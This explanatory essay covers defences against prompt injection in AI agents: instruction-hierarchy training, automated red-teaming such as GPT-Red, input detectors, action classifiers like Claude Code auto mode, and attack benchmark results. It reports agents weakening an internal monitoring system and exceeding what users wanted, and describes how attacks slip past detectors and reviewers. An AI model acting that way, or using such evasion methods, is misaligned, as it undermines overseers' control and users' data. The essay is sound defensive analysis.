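Even a model that tries to follow every instruction has to interpret them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system after interpreting routine coding instructions as permission to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. One of the instructions was to preserve monitoring "as appropriate", and IT-Online observes that this wording left the agent to make a decision that affected security.

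Instructions such as "only where necessary" usually work among colleagues. A manager who asks a clerk to share salary data "only where necessary" relies on the clerk to know that auditors may need it and suppliers don't. If she puts the same phrase in an AI assistant's prompt, the assistant has to make that judgement from whatever information it has, which may include a stranger's email explaining why sharing the data is necessary. An attacker could therefore get the data by convincing the assistant that the condition is met, without persuading it to break a rule.

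More precise wording reduces this problem. "Send salary data only to addresses in the personnel department" leaves much less to interpretation. But the developer has to anticipate exceptions, such as the annual audit, or the assistant will refuse legitimate work. Someone also has to decide what the assistant should do when a task conflicts with a restriction. Asking the manager is usually safest, unless it happens so often that she starts approving requests without reading them.

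Making a rule more precise also makes the prompt less necessary as a safeguard. For example, a rule about permitted email addresses requires no judgement, so a few lines of code in the mail system can enforce it.

### What belongs in a prompt and what belongs in code

Developers can decide how to enforce a rule by considering what would happen if the model broke it once in a thousand times. The prompt alone is enough if an occasional violation would do little harm, as when an assistant writes a summary that is too long. Rules that prevent serious harm need code outside the model, since sending a company's salary file to a stranger even once would be a serious data breach.

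The prompt is the right place for the assistant's task, its style, facts about the company that anyone may know, and guidance that requires an understanding of language. For example, the developer can tell the assistant to mention requests in emails without acting on them, and to point out messages that seem to be addressed to an AI. No simple program could do this well, and an occasional mistake is tolerable if other controls limit the damage.

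Passwords and access keys belong in the code that runs the tools. OWASP recommends keeping descriptions of user roles and permissions out of the prompt, and enforcing permissions outside the model, where the result is predictable and auditors can check it. Limits on payments, deletions and outgoing mail belong in code for the same reason. If an agent's tasks require different levels of access, OWASP recommends dividing them among several agents, each with only the access it needs.

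Some rules belong in both the prompt and the software that enforces them. If the mail system blocks messages to unfamiliar addresses unless the manager approves them, the developer should say so in the prompt. The assistant can then ask for her approval at the start, instead of writing a message, having it blocked and looking for another way to send it.

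## The case for training models to resist and detecting attacks

A rule in a prompt works only when the model follows it, and a company that trains models can make them follow such rules more reliably. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all train their models to resist injections, and add detectors to catch some of the attacks that get through.

Supporters of training argue that an assistant has to read strangers' text to do useful work, as in the salary case. In a post on its model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to draft replies to the meeting requests in her recent emails, one of which contains a hidden injection. An agent with a browser can also fill in forms, click buttons and download files on pages its developer has never seen, so a list of permitted email recipients wouldn't be enough to keep it safe. It therefore has to learn whose requests to carry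 out.

Anthropic wrote in the same post that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection, and OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says it wants agents to handle valuable tasks without significant risk from injection, which requires making successful attacks rare but doesn't require eliminating them.

### Ranking instructions by source

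Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) described OpenAI's method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that lets every program do anything, and proposed training models to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message came first, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output and, last, the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails.

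A model that ignored everything except the system message would be useless, so the ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the chatbot should speak Spanish. Wallace and colleagues call this instruction aligned. A misaligned instruction opposes the higher-ranking ones or is unrelated to them, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

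The researchers made training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they had a model write a request with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placed the parts at different levels of the ranking. They then trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the developer. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as it would have without the conflicting text.

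Training a model to resist indirect injection required realistic attacks, so researchers trained a second model to write them. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, and rewarded the attacking model when text it had inserted in search results confused the target model. They then trained the target model to answer as though the inserted text were not there.

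With this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo became up to 63% more robust in the main tests. It also improved against jailbreaks and against injections through tools other than browsers, though the training had included neither. Describing the ranking in the system prompt was far less effective than training. But the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

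"The Instruction Hierarchy" simplifies the problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool output as misaligned, meaning the model should ignore it. This is a safe default, but an assistant that followed it strictly couldn't obey a manager who says "do what Anna asks in her email".

### How IH-Challenge creates conflicts

OpenAI's current ranking has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. The system message now holds the model provider's own rules, and the company that builds the application writes the developer message. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure. It begins with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses. At each level *i*, starting from the top, *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at that level, and the procedure narrows the choice:

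*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the developer forbids the office assistant to send salary data outside the company, and the manager asks for a summary of her mail. Many responses satisfy both the developer and the manager. If a stranger then emails to ask for the salary file, no response can satisfy all three, so the assistant should ignore the stranger's request.

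However, the procedure has a gap when the stranger's request conflicts with nothing above it. If the developer had written no rule about salaries, the assistant could satisfy all three instructions by summarising the mail and also sending the file, and a literal reading of the procedure would require it to do both. The ranking therefore protects the manager only if a higher level already excludes what the stranger wants, for example through a general rule that text from tools has no authority of its own. The blanket rule in the 2024 paper avoided this problem.

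OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways that training a model to follow the ranking can go wrong. The model may fail a task because it is too difficult, and so learn nothing about the ranking. If another language model grades the answers, it may misgrade some and reward the wrong behaviour. The model can also learn to refuse everything, which earns a high safety score but makes it useless.

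OpenAI has published IH-Challenge, a set of simple training tasks that short programs can grade. A language model drafts each task in advance. The draft contains a high-ranking instruction (such as never to reveal a certain PIN), an empty space for a lower-ranking message, and a program to check the response. The researchers test the program on sample responses that should pass or fail, then review it by hand.

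During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails fills the space. It writes a message, tries it on the current version of the target and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The target then gives several responses to the final message, the program grades them, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. The attacking model doesn't change, but its attacks become harder to resist because it tests them on a target that keeps improving.

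One group of tasks penalises refusals. In these tasks, the high-ranking message might say that a password is not confidential, while the request for it looks like an attempt to steal a secret. The model has to give the password to earn the reward.

### Gains and costs of IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, in this way. They measured robustness as the share of test prompts in which the model followed the highest-ranking instruction despite a conflicting one.

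| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injection | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

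The trained model improved on a broad range of benchmarks, most of which differ from the training tasks, but the gains were uneven. The perfect score comes from a fixed collection of attacks that OpenAI assembled itself, while the score on the public test rose by only three percentage points. Training also made the model's chat answers worse in ways users would notice, as they compared less well with o1's and scored lower for style.

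A further experiment shows that choosing a model by its robustness score alone can mean choosing a less helpful one. When the researchers left the tasks that penalise refusals out of training, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%. But the model's helpfulness score on safety tests was 61.3%, compared with 77.3% when training included those tasks.

The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them revise their attacks after each failure. The testers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against that one. When the researchers trained another model to attack the trained version, the attacker's success rate started low but rose steadily. The training made successful attacks harder to find, but an attacker with enough patience or computing power could still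 find some.

### GPT-Red and self-play

People can't write attacks fast enough to train a large model. Automating the work was difficult at first because the attacking model needs a reward, and an attacker can use an injection to cause anything the user doesn't want, from stealing a file to answering in the wrong language. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pointed out that no single grader covers all these goals. OpenAI later described, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its browser agent.

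OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which the company trained a model, also called GPT-Red, to attack other models. The training took place in simulated scenarios and used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind. Each scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a web page, and what counts as a successful attack, which solves the grading problem separately for each scenario.

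OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, with GPT-Red attacking a varied group of defending models that learned at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack succeeded. The defenders earned one for both resisting the attack and completing their original task, so refusing the task earned them nothing. As the defenders improved, familiar attacks stopped earning rewards and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

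After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way for each model since GPT-5.3. One of these predecessors found an attack that relies on forged reasoning, a weakness that Ye and colleagues also exploited. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red because criminals could use it.

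In a copy of an earlier public competition, GPT-Red defeated GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. Anthropic had written in its Opus 4.5 post that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, but that may be changing. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell expensive goods for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

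The figures for the trained models need more caution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in scenarios that the training had not included. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's injections, and criminals may use other methods. Direct injection may also be easier to resist than indirect injection, which is the kind that threatens the manager. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its newer model scores of 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect.

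OpenAI says the training did not affect the model's normal abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests. If so, the training avoided the side effects that Guo and colleagues found, but this is the company's own assessment.

### Classifiers and probes on incoming text

A detector can examine text before the model acts on it. The usual kind is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to tell injections from ordinary text. It scores each new text, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the application blocks the text or adds a warning. Anthropic's classifiers look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. Google screens emails and web pages before they reach the part of Gemini that plans its actions, though its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* concedes that "no detector catches every injection attempt".

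Detectors can contribute more than training does. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded when it had the company's improved safeguards. An earlier version of the safeguards had reduced the rate only to 7.6%, so the presence of a detector is weak evidence of protection unless its effectiveness has been measured.

A probe examines the model's activations, the numbers that it computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. In the simplest kind, the activations form a list *h*. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight from a list *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

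score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Developers find a probe's weights by running the model on many examples, some with injections and some without, and choosing the values that best separate the two groups. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. It may also detect an injection that looks innocent, if the model has begun to process it as a command. Ye and colleagues predicted attacks from internal activity, which suggests that this can work. But only someone with access to the model's internals can run a probe, so a company that rents its model depends on the supplier to run one.

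Developers can save compute by checking everything with a probe and using a classifier only on the few suspicious cases. According to the security firm NeuralTrust, Anthropic does this in Opus 5 to stop people from using the model for hacking. A probe screens all conversations and passes the suspicious ones to a language model for closer examination. Those safeguards target malicious users, but the same arrangement could screen for injections.

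### Auto mode and the checking of actions

Detectors can also examine what an agent is about to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or change to a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a detector scans the text the agent reads and a classifier checks the actions it proposes.

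The input detector scans every file, web page and command result before the agent receives it. Anthropic calls it a probe but doesn't say whether it examines activations or text. If something looks like an injection, the detector leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and keep to what the user asked for.

On the output side, simple rules let the agent read files and edit those in the current project without delay. Most other actions go to the classifier, a separate language model that compares them with the user's request and with more than twenty default rules, such as a ban on sending internal data outside. The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and it reasons at length only if that decision is to block.

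The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds everything else the agent has read, so an attacker's text can't reach the classifier directly. It also withholds the agent's explanations, because a deceived agent might produce convincing reasons for a harmful action.

In the salary case, such a classifier would receive the manager's request for a summary of her mail, followed by an attempt to email salaries to an outside address. It could block the email without knowing what the stranger had written. But if the manager had asked the assistant to do what Anna's email says, the classifier couldn't check the action against Anna's request. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in Claude Code, where the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name of a job in a legitimate search result or invented it.

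OpenAI released a comparable reviewer for its programming agent, Codex, in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. They report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect such systems to provide guarantees.

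Anthropic now relies widely on auto mode. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An update of 22 October announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow a week later.

### Whether the layers fail independently

Two detectors are worth much more if they fail on different attacks. The chance that an attack gets past both is

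P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their failures are unrelated, but still 10% when the same attacks fool both.

Anthropic argues that its layers "compound" because the classifier never receives the text that deceived the agent. That is a good reason to expect the layers to fail in different cases, especially compared with the monitor that Guo and colleagues tested. Their monitor was a copy of the trained model that checked the model's responses, and it received the whole conversation, including the attack. It lowered the human testers' success rate only from 11.7% to 7.1%.

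Hiding the attacker's text doesn't make the layers fully independent, because the attacker can still influence which action the agent proposes. A mildly worded injection that asks for something close to the user's task is harder for the input detector to recognise, and the resulting action is harder for the classifier to fault. Rehberger's August 2026 attack on auto mode with Opus 5 is an example. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three or four of every five runs, and that each step was reasonable by itself.

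Anthropic's published measurements don't settle the question. When it introduced auto mode, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, but it gave no miss rate for the input detector and no figure for attacks that had already passed it. Anthropic later commissioned an evaluation by Trajectory Labs that tested the layers together, and none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without these safeguards, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts across the three models, so the detectors had almost nothing to catch.

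The same evaluation is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, because the model it protected was more vulnerable. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time without the reviewer and 5.83% with it, a reduction of about 70%. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer had stopped 99.3% of artificial injection cases. If it had done as well here, only about 0.13% of attacks would have succeeded.

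The comparison is rough because the two tests used different attacks and took place months apart, a competitor paid for the second one, and some harmful actions may have stayed inside the sandbox and so never reached the reviewer. Still, it is a reason not to multiply catch rates from separate tests, since the attacks that get past a well-trained model may be unusually good at getting past the next layer as well.

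Developers can give a classifier better information without exposing it to the attacker's text. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks inserted into records of real programming work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the classifier improved on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

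### False alarms, abandoned tasks and delay

Injections are rare among ordinary messages, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million emails, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags nearly 10,000. A company that blocked every flagged email would lose about 100 genuine messages for each attack it stopped.

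Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. The quick first stage of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 1.8% of the artificial thefts. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised missed thefts to 5.7%. The full classifier also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. When the full classifier let these actions through, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

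A false alarm rate of 0.4% still matters in long tasks. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions that need checking, and each independently has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the classifier has a 55% chance of blocking at least one. Auto mode therefore tells the agent why an action was blocked and lets the agent look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to decide. If no user is available, it ends the task.

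OpenAI reports similar results from its own use of Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer rejected seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Interruptions this rare are a minor inconvenience for most users, but an attacker might exploit them. Someone who can't steal the manager's data could still make her assistant stop repeatedly by sending her emails that look like injections.

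Checks also take time and computing power, so developers may be tempted to skip some of them. Microsoft may have done so with Copilot's later requests in the Reprompt attack. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at judging risk, yet their reviewer runs on GPT-5.4 with little reasoning. Anthropic saves time by running the slow second stage of its classifier only on flagged actions, and it no longer charges subscribers on individual and team plans for the classifier's work.

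These drawbacks look smaller next to those of asking people to approve actions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had answered at least 50 requests caught only about 5%. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison also pointed out that auto mode would still have let through the other 11%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

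## What attack tests show about trained resistance

Training and detectors have cut measured attack success rates to a few per cent, and to zero in some tests. These rates cover only the attacks tested, and a determined attacker will try others. A low rate is therefore reassuring only if the attackers in the test were skilled and free to adapt to the defence.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

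In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Their designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The researchers chose the attack method that seemed most likely to work on each defence. They trained attacking models by reinforcement learning and used the kind of automated search that had defeated spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. They also tried calculating from a model's weights which tokens to change, but found this unreliable. Participants in their online competition also attacked the defences.

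StruQ and MetaSecAlign both train a model to ignore instructions in its data, but this training gave little protection. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tested. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, such as a reminder of a company policy that required deleting a file. A detector strict enough to flag such notes would also flag many genuine ones.

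Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injection. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. An attacker who knew how MELON worked raised that to 95% by writing injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was only summarising.

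On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against human attackers.

These results don't show that all training is useless. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the search attack on the detectors used each detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't get. The trained defences' designers had also trained them on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training produced real robustness only when the attacks kept adapting to the model as it learned. OpenAI has since trained models in this way with IH-Challenge and GPT-Red, so the 96% attack success rate against MetaSecAlign doesn't predict how GPT-5.6 would do. But it does show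 that the 2% rate on fixed attacks was a poor measure of MetaSecAlign's resistance.

### An attacker with six attempts

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited attacker. It could plant text where an agent would read it, and then received only the attack's success rate. It wasn't told which defence was running or what the user would ask. A language model used the earlier results to guess why some attacks had failed and write a new one. It had six rounds to do this for each target.

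With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive attacker succeeded in 28.0% of cases after six rounds. That is roughly half the 52.4% success rate the same attacker had with no defence. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%, so the same detector's performance depended heavily on the agent model.

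A detector can get too much credit when the model already resists the attacks used in the test. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so a detector that did nothing would have had an excellent score. PIGuard and another detector, ProtectAI, also removed material that agents needed, and reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half.

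Ma and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how much the user had left open. Some requests specified everything, such as changing an address to one the user had typed. Others left the action to outside content, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, 17.3% of attacks succeeded on fully specified requests and 54.2% on requests that left the action open. An injection in a to-do list can be just another item on the list, so it doesn't have to look like a command.

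A manager who tells her assistant to do what Anna's email asks is making an open-ended request. A single average can understate the risk in such tasks, which are the ones people most want to delegate. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the difficulty with open-ended requests doesn't depend on the model's age. Defences that limited the agent's actions from outside the model mostly avoided this difficulty.

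### A competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, held a larger public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored the competition, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

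In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary job, such as checking a user's email. The attacker controlled part of one message, file or web page and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of what had happened.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seventeenfold difference is good evidence that training matters. Scores on a test of science questions were only weakly related to resistance, and that relationship could have been due to chance.

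The researchers calculated the percentages by dividing successes by all attempts, including practice ones that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks that participants submitted, 12.8% succeeded. That figure is too high to use as a general success rate, because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

The concealment requirement also lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks also met the conditions for the agent's reply. If the manager's assistant emails the salaries to a stranger, they have leaked even if the assistant tells her afterwards.

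The success rate per attempt can also make a model seem safer than it is in a particular scenario. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Most of the 272,000 attacks were poor, but a criminal would send one that had already worked rather than one picked at random. A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. One of them used a template that worked, with minor changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

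An attacker could also develop an attack on a different model from the one he is targeting. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models tested, but no attack taken from Qwen3 VL, a vulnerable model, worked on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, since participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. That is fair for comparison with a stranger who knows neither the conversation nor the target action. But the bound isn't strict, because practice attempts and the concealment rule both lowered the rates, and better attackers might have succeeded more often.

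### Claude Opus 5 and fifteen attempts

Gray Swan later built a benchmark from a new round of the competition, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes the results. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any other company.

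Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while other companies' models may have had some, so the comparison doesn't favour Anthropic in that respect. However, participants wrote the attacks in early 2026, before Opus 5 came out, so the benchmark measures how well Opus 5 resists attacks that people developed against other models and hadn't adapted to its weaknesses.

The figures for repeated attempts need some arithmetic. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

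1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be about 3.0% for Opus 5 and about 38% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reported rates after 15 attempts are lower for both models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows the same effect over more attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark.

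| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so attempts aren't independent. Several attempts may succeed where a model is vulnerable, but the attacker needs only one, and extra attempts achieve little where the model is resistant.

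Anthropic tested Opus 5 as an agent that operates a computer screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance, the attacker would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. Instead, all of its roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where it succeeded about 7.5% of the time, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe any of the scenarios.

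A company can't tell from the average which scenario its own assistant resembles. The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who studies each failure can improve his chances, so 15 attempts might achieve more than the formula predicts.

Comparable figures for other companies are scarce. VentureBeat found that by spring 2026 Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks through connected services, and Google had published none for Gemini. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI later reported few failures against direct injection but more when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. These scores come from different attacks and settings, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models.

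### Opus 5 in coding and browsing

In its coding tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Shade had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's input detectors switched on, the success rate fell to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to four.

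The attacker had been trained on the same 40 scenarios, which made attacking Opus 5 easier. But that training was against earlier models, and the attacker wasn't retrained against Opus 5, which made it harder. Opus 4.8's rate in this test was 7.03%, more than twelve times Opus 5's. Some of that improvement may be real, and some may be because the attacker had learned the weaknesses of older models. Anthropic doesn't name the models used to train the attacker, so the two effects are hard to separate.

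In earlier system cards, Anthropic also reported a live bug bounty, in which people could earn money for successfully attacking the newest model. Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the card lacked the test that would have shown the most about what a determined human attacker could do.

The browser test has the most impressive result. Professional testers supplied attacks for 129 scenarios that had not appeared in training, and made ten attempts in each. Anthropic ran its models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, both without safeguards and with auto mode. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with extended thinking on.

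| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

These results are much better evidence for the detectors than the Trajectory Labs evaluation, which gave them almost nothing to catch. Without safeguards, about 400 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, and with auto mode only one did. Nearly as many succeeded on Mythos 5 without safeguards, and none did with auto mode. So auto mode can protect a model that is easy to deceive, at least against these attacks.

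Anthropic describes the test as adaptive but doesn't say whether the testers refined their attacks with auto mode running. If they didn't, the zeros resemble the perfect score PIGuard had before its attacker was given six rounds to adapt.

Even with ideal attackers, 129 scenarios would be too few to show that Opus 5 has solved browser-based injection, as The Decoder suggested it might have. If a share *q* of scenarios is vulnerable, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 129 is (1 − *q*)^129. This chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 2.3%, which is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would give a much lower but misleading limit, because the ten attempts in each scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

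The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the sample, and one good attack of another kind can succeed far more often than the sample suggests. Rehberger's August attack on Opus 5 in auto mode worked in most of its runs, although it targeted Claude Code rather than the browser agent.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described an earlier browser result of 1% more cautiously, as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in alignment tests of its newer flagship doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the manager can't tell from that how Astra would treat a stranger's email.

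### More attacks in training, weaker defences

Developers often report how many successful attacks they used to train a model. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on more attacks makes a model safer. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small open models in 560 practice tasks, then trained the models to resist each attacker's successful attacks. They then tested the models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three unfamiliar attacks, two of which adapted to the model over about 250 attempts per task.

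PISmith was a more successful attacker than RL-Hammer. On Qwen3-4B, it broke 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. Yet in three of the four set-ups, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack afterwards. The table shows the success rate of the best of the three attacks, with the number of tasks in brackets.

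| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-8B, copying correct responses | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct responses | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

Three of the four differences amount to one or two tasks and could easily be chance. On Llama-8B, the two attackers had collected almost the same number of attacks, 1,671 and 1,783, so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of quantity. The two Qwen differences go in opposite directions. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more attacks always produce a stronger defence, but it doesn't show that they usually produce a weaker one.

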